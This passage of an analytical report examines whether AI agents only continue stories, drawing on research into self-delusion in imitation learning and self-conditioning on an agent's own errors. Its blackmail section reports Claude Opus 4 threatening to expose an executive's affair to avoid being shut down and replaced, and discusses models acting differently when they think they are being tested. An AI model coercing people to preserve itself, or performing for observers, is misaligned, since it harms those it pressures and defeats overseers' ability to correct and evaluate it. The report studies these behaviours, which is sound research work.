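A fact missing from the text can do similar harm. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that was trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and can't look anything up. It names France as the champions, as a knowledgeable person would have in 2018. If the chatbot had a search tool and used it, the correct answer could enter the text, and a character who cares about accuracy would probably accept it.

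### The blackmail scenarios

Text that a model receives from outside can still be part of a story if the person who wrote it made it up. This possibility is central to the dispute over *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Lynch and colleagues. The researchers gave models a business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. The model could learn from the emails that the company was about to shut it down and replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In the main version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs.

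In this report's terms, the shutdown is a disturbance and blackmail is a new means to the model's original goal. Critics objected that the planted details steered the model toward this continuation. An email about an affair has no obvious use in the story except as leverage, and plots in which an AI turns on people to save itself are common. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged the problem and compared it to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown early in a play must go off later.

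They also ran a version in which they instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test, and sorted the runs by what it wrote. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test.

In this comparison, blackmail was less than one-eighth as common when the model wrote that it was in a test. This counts against one version of the criticism, that the model recognized an obvious exercise and played along. If that were the main cause, blackmail should have been more common in those cases.

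The higher rate of blackmail in runs where the model called the situation real is much weaker evidence against the plot-extension argument itself. The model wrote "this is real", so that sentence is part of the story too, and a story in which the AI believes it is in danger continues differently from one in which it knows that examiners are watching. A model that wanted to avoid replacement and to look good in tests would also produce this pattern. And because the runs were not randomly assigned, whatever led the model to call the situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. An experimenter could address this last problem by varying the evidence that the situation is real, but the other two would remain.

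According to Berger and Dung, Smith and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to tests of deception. They say that researchers often use plainly fictional scenarios, and that models sometimes answer with stage directions and descriptions of their character's movements. In one scenario, the model plays a secret-service agent and addresses the other party as "Mr. President". Berger and Dung think this sort of role-play is easy to recognise and stop. But an agent with real tools can do harm whether or not it is role-playing. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user who has sent real money to a real account will take little comfort in learning that the agent was only playing a role.

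### Why the stories would keep ending in New York

Nate Soares (So8res) gave a reason to care less about the internal states behind a system's behaviour. Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that a long task in a complicated world keeps producing unforeseen obstacles. A system that changed its target after each obstacle would rarely reach its original one. A system that reliably reaches its original target must therefore be steering toward it, as a good chess program steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

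Suppose an agent handles 100 trips, each of which goes wrong in a different way, and still gets its users to their meetings in 95 of them. A proponent of the plot-extension argument can say that each log is a story, but then has to explain why so many of the stories end with the user at the meeting. The natural answer is that a text about a competent assistant most likely continues with the assistant doing what works. But what works depends on the timetable and on which seats are free, so the model has to work out what those facts allow before it can write that continuation. In the case of the woman with the meeting, working this out is most of what revising a plan requires.

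This shows less about goals than it may seem to. One commenter on the post asked why a user couldn't ask the system at each point which action would best serve the goal, and ask again whenever something happened. Another imagined a six-month project in which a person rates the AI's actions an hour at a time. The AI might then care only about producing actions that look good to the rater, even though the project as a whole still achieved its goal. The person, program and model would together be steering toward that goal. Soares also thought that the target a system pursues need not be the one its trainers intended, though he said he offered even less argument for this.

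His examples of tasks that AI handled badly at the time include writing a long series of books with lots of foreshadowing. So some stories are long tasks, because the early chapters have to set up an ending that hasn't been written yet. One commenter replied that a writer, human or AI, could first decide what will happen, note it down, and then write toward it. This is the same remedy as recording the object in twenty questions. If it works, a system can keep to a distant target because the text it reads contains that target, and the fact that it only continues text is no longer a reason to expect it to lose track of the target.

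### What training settles

The first step of the plot-extension argument infers what models do from what they were trained to do. Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either, and a monk can choose celibacy. According to a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns during a person's lifetime by predicting its next sensory input, yet nobody infers from this that people only predict.

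His evidence about language models comes from Anthropic's research on how Claude decides where to break a line of text, which is a next-token prediction task. The researchers found that the model represents the position in the line on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and compares it with other quantities by rotating these curves. Training on prediction produced this mechanism, but nobody could have worked it out from the training objective.

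A model trained to continue text won't necessarily follow a plot when the plot conflicts with the facts. It might instead have learned a model of the world and use that. This also applies to what janus inferred from training, which is why the words "insofar as it is inner-aligned" matter so much in janus's essay.

But Alexander's argument doesn't show that models follow the facts. If the training objective doesn't determine what a model learns, the model could have learned how flights work or how stories about flights go, and most likely it has learned some of each. He also allows that human and AI algorithms differ and that some of the differences may be important. He was arguing against the claim that AI isn't really thinking, but a model could really think and still be making up a story, as a novelist does when inventing an airline's reply.

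### Where plots and facts disagree

The remaining part of the plot-extension argument concerns the last factor in the two formulas, which takes the model from the reply to the next action. A model that continues a story can revise a plan, and when the replies come from the environment, real events can prompt the revision. But the model learned how people respond to setbacks partly from fiction and from people who were responding badly. janus gave the example of the ambitious villain who falls because of an oversight caused by hubris. A model that has learned this pattern well could make its character overlook something the model itself can notice.

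Marks and colleagues describe a possible case of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions tended to be worse when it did. They think models probably express such emotions because a human in that position would, not because training rewarded it. The panic came in response to events in the game, so the model had registered those events and its behaviour had changed, apparently for the worse. But the hard situations may have caused both the panic and the bad decisions.

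In most tasks, the conventional response in a story is also the sensible one, since people in stories look for another flight when theirs is cancelled. To tell which one a model is following, an experimenter needs a situation in which they lead to different actions. Suppose every Friday flight is full, but one on Saturday lands three hours before the woman's meeting. The sensible choice is to wait a day. If the log reads like a story about a determined traveller, a model that only continues the story may put her on the night bus to Seattle instead.

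## How a predictor can mistake its own actions for evidence

An agent can respond badly to a setback even when the airline's replies are real and its model predicts human behaviour perfectly. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) traced one such failure to the agent's own earlier actions, which stay in the context. When people act on something they know, their actions reveal it. A model trained on records of such people learns to infer what they knew from what they did. It may then make the same inference from its own action, even if that action was a guess. Ortega and colleagues called this self-delusion.

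Suppose a model learns to book flights from the logs of human clerks, who phone the airline whenever the booking system returns an unclear error. The logs include the requests and the errors but not the phone calls. A clerk who resends a request has usually just heard that the flight is running, so a second request in the logs is good evidence that the flight will leave. The model then takes over, gets an unclear error and resends the request without phoning anyone. If it treats its own second request as it would a clerk's, it will assign a higher probability to the flight running, even though it has no new information about the flight.

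### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega and colleagues explained the mechanism with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Let $\Theta$ be the number of the box with the prize, $A$ the box that somebody opens, and $O$ what is inside it. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model trains on many records of $A$ and $O$ that leave out $\Theta$.

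First, the model only watches. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, the model conditions on this, which means that it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule on learning that the event happened:

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{P(a{=}1 \mid \theta{=}1)\,P(\theta{=}1)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a{=}1 \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')} = \frac{1 \cdot \frac12}{1 \cdot \frac12 + 0 \cdot \frac12} = 1$$

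It predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right every time.

Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it conditions on this action as before, the formula gives the same answer, and the model is again certain of a prize. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2, but half the time it finds a frog.

The error comes from $\Theta$, which is a confounder, a hidden variable that influences both the action and the outcome. The location of the prize determined which box the expert opened, but it had no influence on which box the model opened. The notation $do(a)$ marks an action that is set from outside in this way, called an intervention. To work out what follows from an intervention, one deletes the influence of $\Theta$ on $A$ and keeps everything else:

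$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac12, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac12$$

This is correct, because opening a box at random gives no information about where the prize was. An intervention does give information about what it causes, though not about what came before it, so agents shouldn't always ignore their own actions. If someone put the prize into whichever box the agent chose, the choice would determine where the prize is, and the calculation with $do(a)$ would give that result too.

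Once the agent has also seen what is in the box, the two ways of updating give these posteriors (probabilities after the evidence), where $\propto$ means "is proportional to":

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(o \mid \theta, a)\; P(a \mid \theta)\; P(\theta)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \;\propto\; P(o \mid \theta, a)\; P(\theta)$$

The probability for each box is the formula's right-hand side for that box, divided by the total for both boxes. The only difference between the formulas is that the first includes the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would have taken this action if $\theta$ were true.

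### What three frogs do to the belief

In the original problem, the first formula becomes 0/0 when a frog appears, because the model has given that event a probability of zero. A noisy version shows how failure affects the belief. Its numbers were calculated for this text and don't come from the paper.

Suppose the expert opens the right box 90% of the time. The light is poor, so anyone who looks into a box identifies its contents correctly 80% of the time. The prize stays in the same box. The agent opens box 1 three times and sees a frog each time.

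It is easiest to follow the odds, the probability that the prize is in box 1 divided by the probability that it is in box 2. They start at 1. Let $e = 0.9$ be the expert's reliability and $q = 0.8$ the observation's. If the prize is in box 1, the agent sees a frog there with probability $1-q$, and if it is in box 2, with probability $q$. So each frog multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{1-q}{q} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} = \frac14.$$

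If the agent's own choice counts as evidence too, there is a second factor, because an expert would open box 1 with probability $e$ if the prize were there and $1-e$ if it weren't:

$$\frac{e}{1-e} \cdot \frac{1-q}{q} = 9 \cdot \frac14 = 2.25$$

The agent imitates the expert, so its belief also determines how likely it is to open box 1 again.

| Frogs seen in box 1 | Belief in box 1 if actions count as evidence | Chance of opening it again | Belief in box 1 if they do not | Chance of opening it again |
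|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.015 | 0.11 |

With the first kind of updating, if the expert is more reliable than the observation, each failure strengthens the agent's false belief about the box and makes the agent more likely to try that box again. This happens whenever the factor is greater than 1, so whenever $e/(1-e) > q/(1-q)$, which for two boxes means $e > q$.

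The example also assumes the expert chooses afresh each time, so every repetition counts as new evidence. If the expert instead chose once and stuck to that box, only the agent's first choice would add a factor of 9. The agent would still be deluded after the first frog, with a belief of 0.69, but more frogs would correct it, lowering the belief to 0.36 after the second and 0.12 after the third.

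Ortega and colleagues made the fresh-choice assumption in a larger example, a five-armed bandit, which is a slot machine whose arms pay out at different rates. The best arm paid 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the imitator pulls an arm, gets nothing, and counts the pull as evidence, it doubles the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any one other arm. The pull multiplies the odds by 6, because the expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any particular other one, and the missing payout multiplies them by $\frac13$, giving $6 \times \frac13 = 2$. With more than two options, the effect of a pull depends on that sixfold ratio rather than on the expert being right only 60% of the time.

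The paper shows three runs of twenty rounds in which the imitator treated its own pulls as evidence, and three in which it treated them as interventions. In one of the evidence runs, it pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds, although arm 1 was the best and arm 3 paid only five times. By the paper's probabilities, those 19 rounds raise the odds that arm 3 rather than arm 1 is best by a factor of about 31 billion if pulls count as evidence, and lower them by a factor of about 20,000 if only the rewards do. Another evidence run also settled on a wrong arm, and the third found the right one. In all three intervention runs, the imitator was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end. Six runs only illustrate the theory, but *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) found the same difference in its own bandit problem.

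### The remedy and what it requires

Ortega and colleagues proposed changing the training so that the agent chooses a box itself, and this action goes into the history. The expert then reveals which box it would have opened, and training penalises the agent more if it gave that choice a lower probability. They called this counterfactual teaching, because the error signal is about an action that nobody took. For its predictions of what it will see, the agent gets an ordinary, factual error signal from what it does see.

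This works because the actions in the history now come from an agent that doesn't know where the prize is. Those actions no longer help predict what the expert would do, so the agent learns to rely on the observations. With enough training, its action probabilities approach $P(a_{t+1} \mid do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t})$. It then behaves as if it picked a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and did what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. This strategy, called Thompson sampling, keeps the agent exploring while it is uncertain.

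However, the expert has to be present during training. If a recorded expert opened box 1 and the agent picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A different recording that starts with box 2 may come from an occasion when the prize was somewhere else. More recordings don't solve this problem, and Ortega and colleagues left it open. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes later methods for handling this kind of hidden fact, but they use an interactive demonstrator or a simulator. The first stage of language-model training has only recordings.

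*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) showed that an agent can also unlearn the delusion without an expert, by training on its own attempts. The agent had to open a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the last five changed at random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code. A small model trained on their games learned the first ten settings, then guessed the rest and predicted that the lock would open. Its prediction error was 1.39. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, marking a game as a failure if the lock stayed shut, and the error fell to 0.18.

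The agent had stopped treating its guesses as proof, but it found the code hardly more often than before, 17.1% of the time compared with 16.3%. The failure labels were also essential to the method. Ortega and colleagues warned that if a model's text is returned to a training corpus unchanged, training on it will only confirm the model's delusions.

A network trained this way may not compute the correct posterior. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested small models that had learned to name the best arm of a bandit from histories that an uninformed player could have produced. In theory, these models should do Thompson sampling. If they do, the order of past rounds should not affect the next choice, and when a model generates its own future pulls and rewards, its action probabilities should on average stay the same. The models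 consistently failed the first test. The variants that could also predict rewards failed the second, even when they played about as well as Thompson sampling. So Ortega and colleagues' derivation describes an ideal that real networks only approximate.

The second test, which checks the martingale property, would not detect self-delusion anyway. In the prize-or-frog problem, the deluded model's guess moves its probability for box 1 to 1 in half of all runs and to 0 in the other half, so the average is still 1/2. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the same property to measure whether a language model's reasoning predictably reinforces its initial belief, so a good result on it wouldn't rule out self-delusion either.

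### When the problem disappears

Conditioning and intervening give the same answer when no variable influences both the action and the outcome, or when the agent can see the variable that does. An agent that already knows where the prize is learns nothing more about its location from the fact that someone opened box 1. Ortega and colleagues noted that observations in many domains contain enough information to reveal the task, which makes the delusion negligible there.

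Reliable observations help even when they aren't conclusive. If the light were good enough for the agent to see correctly 99% of the time, the first frog would multiply the odds by $9 \times \frac{1}{99} = \frac{1}{11}$, and the belief would fall to 0.08. An airline's notice that a flight is cancelled is this kind of observation. An error that might be a temporary fault is much more like a glimpse in poor light, and after one the agent is at greater risk of resending the same request.

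Ortega and colleagues applied their argument to language models, which learn from text by people who knew things that the text leaves out. Their report opens with an imagined dialogue in which a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when asked. But the derivation alone can't show how present models behave, because it assumes that the people in the training data already know the hidden fact. A lot of human text records people who didn't, such as a programmer on a forum who tries a fix, reports that it failed and tries a different one. If the writer was only guessing, $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$ and cancels out, so the model learns nothing false from the guess.

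Mixed data produces a result in between. In another calculation made for this text, half the people in the records are experts as before, and the other half pick a box at random and always switch after seeing a frog. A person's first choice is then right 70% of the time, while the observation is right 80% of the time, so the agent's first frog lowers its belief in box 1 to 0.37. It then opens the same box again only 22% of the time. If it does, it treats its own persistence as a sign of expertise, because no guesser would have gone back. After the second frog its belief is 0.84, exactly as if all the people in the records had been experts. Learning from people who change course therefore makes the loop less likely to start but doesn't rule it out.

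After the first stage of training, companies also train current models on the models' own attempts. This should weaken the delusion if the padlock result carries over, though Douglas and colleagues tested only small models on synthetic games. A model's context also usually marks which text the model wrote and which came from outside. Ortega and colleagues advised treating a symbol the model produced and the same symbol observed from outside as two different symbols. These markers would let a model do that if training encouraged it.

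### Signs of self-delusion in language models

A model that took its own choices as evidence should come to favour whatever it has already done, whether or not that worked. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for this pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models. They gave each model a history of random play on a ten-armed bandit, repeated the last action up to 100 times and asked for the next one. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time, and its choice became less certain as the repetitions increased.

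Schmied and colleagues suspected that the habit comes from supervised training on text. But it nearly disappeared in the larger model, which suggests that it isn't the delusion the theory describes. Douglas and colleagues pointed out that even a perfect predictor of the training data would have that delusion, so a bigger model shouldn't escape it. The small model may just have been copying. The larger model erred differently, by favouring the best arm it had found so far and leaving others untried.

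A model can also stop exploring too early for reasons other than self-delusion. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandits, in some cases to imitate a standard algorithm that chooses arms using only past pulls and rewards. The algorithm uses no information hidden from the model, so imitating it creates no confounder. The trained models earned more on average than untrained ones, but were more likely to fail badly by giving up exploration too soon.

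The experiment closest to the theory is by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then passed on advice that supposedly came from another model, and asked for a final answer. The second prompt showed the model its own first answer in half the conditions and hid it in the other half. With Gemma 3 12B, seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and cut changes of mind from 32.5% to 13.1%. Seeing it should have made no difference, because the first answer contains nothing that the model couldn't work out again.

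The effect vanished when Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the displayed answer came from a different model of similar size, so it only partly matches self-delusion. The predictor in the theory goes wrong because it treats its own words like anyone else's, whereas Gemma gave its own more weight. Kumaran and colleagues attributed this to a drive for self-consistency. They didn't test another possible explanation, which is closer to the theory. In the example conversations that companies use in later training, someone who knows the answer often writes the assistant's part. A model could learn from this that whatever appears in the assistant's place is well informed, and then apply that lesson to its own guesses.

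The model could reject its supposed earlier answer when the truth was easy to see. In a task where it only had to say which of two numbers was even, researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and the model changed that answer 74.5% of the time. We would expect this if an action adds little evidence once observations reveal the hidden fact.

Contrary advice also had a large effect, changing the model's answer in 85.0% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 39.2% when it was visible. With the answer hidden, the model's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify. The model therefore favored its own answer too strongly and overreacted to contradiction, two errors that partly offset each other. GPT-4o showed the same biases. These are all older models, and the advice was a sentence from a supposed colleague, not the result of an action, so an agent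 may weigh an error from a booking system differently.

A recent method for teaching mathematics to models gives a more literal example of acting on knowledge that one doesn't have. A teacher sees the worked solution and gives feedback on a student's own attempts, which resembles counterfactual teaching. According to *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the best such a student can do is match the teacher's behaviour averaged over the solutions the teacher might have seen. But *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) found that some students wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when they were given only the question. A teacher that knows the answer also stops hesitating, as *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) points out, and a student that copies this may lose doubts it needs. This would be self-delusion in the strict sense only if the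 student also became more confident because of what it had written itself.

### Evidence about who is acting

A model's own action can also mislead it about its ability. Douglas and colleagues showed this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A heart on the first turn wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. When players choose at random, a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, because they have to choose two more diamonds. So two-thirds of their wins start with a heart.

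A model trained on these records and asked to continue a winning game will start with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would choose two more and win, because that is the only winning continuation. It usually misses the best plan because it predicts its own later moves from those of weaker players. Douglas and colleagues called this predictor-policy incoherence. In noughts and crosses, training a model further on its own games raised its average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Their measure of incoherence fell and then rose again, which doesn't contradict their theory, since it predicts a decline only in the long run.

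This could affect which new plan the woman's agent chooses. Going through Seattle requires a bus ticket, a flight and a new hotel booking that all fit together. If most people in the training data would have got one of these wrong, the agent may choose a worse plan with a single step. Its own earlier mistakes in the log could further lower its estimate of its chance of success. This is one possible explanation for self-conditioning, the rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own errors.

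## How strongly a model's earlier output steers what it does next

Self-conditioning should matter most in long tasks, because an agent that works for longer reads more of its own text. But a simpler argument against long tasks doesn't need self-conditioning at all. Every step carries some risk of a mistake, so the chance of getting through without one shrinks as the task gets longer. LeCun argued along these lines in a 2023 talk that included a slide with the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" describes models that write by next-token prediction.)

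Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the argument into a formula. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets $t$ steps in a row right with probability $p^t$. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This comes to 69 steps if $p = 0.99$ and 693 steps if $p = 0.999$. Sinha and colleagues therefore drew a more hopeful lesson than LeCun. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets the model handle tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

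The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate at every step, whatever happened before, and that it never corrects a mistake, so one error ruins the task. It overestimates the chance of success if accuracy falls as the task goes on, and underestimates it if the model can repair its mistakes.

An agent booking a trip can repair most of its mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of the steps that follow a correct step, and call this rate $a$. Let $b$ be the chance that it gets a step right after getting one wrong. In the long run, the share of wrong steps is $a/(a+b)$, and a run of wrong steps lasts $1/b$ steps on average. The figures below were calculated for this report.

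| Chance of a right step after a wrong one ($b$) | Share of wrong steps | Average run of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.50 | 2% | 2 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 20 |

All three agents have the same $H_{0.5}$ of 69 steps, because it depends only on what happens up to the first mistake. Self-conditioning can't affect that number, since the context contains no errors until the agent makes one. Self-conditioning lowers $b$, so it matters only for agents that continue after a mistake, as nearly all real agents do.

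### A running total with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues wanted to test how well models carry out a plan without testing whether they can make one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of a hundred common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct replies to "alarm" and then "coach" are 88 and 57.

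Most of the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. By the formula, that corresponds to a constant accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn. Part of the gap arises because the total starts at zero, so the first turn needs no addition. But accuracy on individual turns kept falling after the first turn, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was correct.

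The model's accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with ones they had written themselves, in the same format and with a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. The length of the conversation stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

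Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone does some harm. Larger models were harmed less, and three very large ones, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history. But both these models and the small ones became less accurate as the history contained more errors, so greater size did not remove this self-conditioning.

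Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from models imitating the examples in their prompt, as they are supposed to. The prompt begins with worked examples, and a history of wrong totals acts as further examples. A larger model is better at finding the most likely continuation of a text, and after fifty wrong totals that may be another wrong total.

This is close to what the plot-extension argument predicts. The user's instructions, the dictionary and the next word were the same in every condition, and only the model's earlier output differed. The model continued as the sort of character who makes such mistakes. The experiment doesn't show that a model can't revise a plan, because the user supplied the plan and nothing went wrong with it.

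### What reasoning changes

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

When Sinha and colleagues instructed ordinary Gemma 3 models to think step by step, errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, so writing out the reasoning is not enough by itself to prevent the effect. This comparison is less clean because the history had to contain reasoning as well as answers, and the experimenters had to generate faulty reasoning to go with the faulty totals.

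Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models away from producing the most likely continuation and towards producing whatever succeeds. Or the format may be responsible, because the program deletes a reasoning model's old reasoning from the context, so each turn starts afresh. They also read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers.

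That last observation limits what the result means for agents. A model that doesn't use its past answers avoids being misled by them without detecting that they were wrong. The woman's agent has to read its own record to find out which hotel it booked.

Reasoning also lengthened the tasks that models could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If mistakes were independent and never corrected, as the formula assumes, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 9,750 steps. The models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current limits, but they show that compounding errors don't necessarily rule out a task of a thousand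 steps.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding numbers is very different from real work, so they also went through other researchers' notes on failed agent runs, looking for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These percentages are best read as upper estimates, because an agent that can't do a task will also keep repeating its mistake, and only the running-total experiment isolates the cause.

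### A wrong number that stays wrong

An error in the history can do harm without making new errors more likely, because later steps may build on it. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separated the parts of a task to see which depend on the model's earlier text. The model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, processed 400 records one by one. For each record, it had to write a running count of the records processed, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag the code if it had seen it before.

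Without interference, the model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's earlier lines so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number and never corrected it, although the records were still in its context. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later record, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

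The model had instructions to keep a count, and the obvious way to do that is to add one to the previous number. The result shows that what a model wrote earlier can override what it could work out from the rest of the context. It doesn't reveal a special weakness, because a person would probably also have added one.

The count also went wrong in every run when Serval inserted a block of unrelated prose and codes before each record, but errors in copying and adding didn't clearly increase. In another experiment with the same kind of interruption over 200 steps, 37% of lines had a wrong count. None did with an exact reminder before every record, but 43% did with neutral filler of the same length, so the reminder's extra length doesn't explain the improvement.

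A single reminder was much less reliable. In 15 runs, Serval gave one just after the first error. The count never became right again in five runs, recovered but later went wrong in four, and recovered and stayed right to the end in four. The other two runs recovered only briefly or ended too soon to judge.

This is a small model doing an artificial task, but it suggests how an agent could lose track of a disturbance. The notice that the Friday flight is cancelled appears once in the log. The flight itself may appear in the original plan, the hotel booking and the message to the taxi firm, and each new step that refers to it adds another mention. An agent that restated the cancellation at every step would be safer, provided the reminder came from a reliable source. In Serval's experiments it came from the experimenter, who always knew the true count.

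Some of the decline in long tasks has causes other than earlier mistakes. After step 200, the model missed repeated codes and mistook new ones for repeats about six times as often. Serval still saw these errors increase in runs with no earlier mistakes, though only five such errors remained on each of two machines.

### Forgetting on purpose

If an agent's own text misleads it, deleting some of that text might help. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in eight environments, including mazes, household tasks, web shopping and games. It compared agents that kept their whole history, agents that kept only the last six rounds (a round is one observation and one reply), and agents that let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cut it back to one.

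| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

In the maze, Qwen3-8B scored 39 with its full history and 83 when that history was periodically cleared. Replacing the cleared rounds with a written summary gave it an average score of 68.8 across the eight environments, no better than clearing them without a summary.

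Wan and colleagues looked for an explanation in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. As the context grew, a larger share of attention went to the model's own past replies, while the share going to the user's side of the conversation, which contains the environment's observations, stayed about level. When computing a token in a new reply, the model also gave extra weight to tokens near the same position in its earlier replies, as one would expect if it were copying their form. They called this tendency conversational inertia.

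These measurements are correlational. A model can attend to a token without the token having much effect on the output, and a stuck agent may attend to its old replies because it is stuck. Clearing the history removes observations as well as replies and shortens the context, so the comparison can't separate the harm done by the agent's own words from the harm done by length. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by keeping the length fixed.

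Wan and colleagues have some more direct evidence from training. They recorded which actions a model chose in the same situation with a long history and with a short one, then trained it to prefer the short-history action, without checking which action worked better. Attention to the matching positions in old replies fell by more than 10%. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with its full history and from 68.9 to 72.5 with clearing. But Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed, and got slightly worse with its full history.

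The models are small, and keeping the full history lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores only slightly on average. In two environments, the full history was the best of these three options for GPT-4o-mini. It scored 62.0 on household tasks with the full history and 52.5 with six rounds, and 45.5 and 37.8 on web shopping. Deleting rounds frees an agent from its old habits, but in such tasks it may also remove the news that a cupboard was empty or a flight was cancelled. An agent that has forgotten the cancellation may book the same flight again.

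### Repeating an answer

The running total changes at every turn, so a model can't get it wrong simply by repeating itself. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied a task where repetition alone can produce a wrong answer. They asked a question, inserted a wrong answer as if the model had already given it, and asked the same question again. In other trials, the user suggested the wrong answer instead. The researchers never told the model that the answer was wrong.

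In tests of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy on spatial reasoning problems fell by an average of 37% after the model's supposed earlier mistakes and 39% after the user's suggestion. Accuracy in programming fell by 36% after five turns of supposed mistakes and 45% after the user's suggestion.

Planted mistakes lowered accuracy more when they were repeated. Three small models took six multiple-choice tests. Depending on the model, average accuracy across the tests dropped by 10 to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24 to 62% after five. Seven small models also answered a set of difficult science questions with four options each. After ten repetitions of a planted wrong answer, 75 to 99% of a model's wrong choices matched it, compared with the roughly one third expected by chance if it had no influence. The planted answers were random wrong options, not mistakes that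 the model was especially likely to make by itself.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the spatial problems fell even though it could reason before answering. So reasoning doesn't always protect a model against its earlier output, although the running-total test might suggest that it does. In that test the user asked for something new at every turn, whereas here the user repeats the same request without complaint, which a model could take as a sign that its first answer was acceptable.

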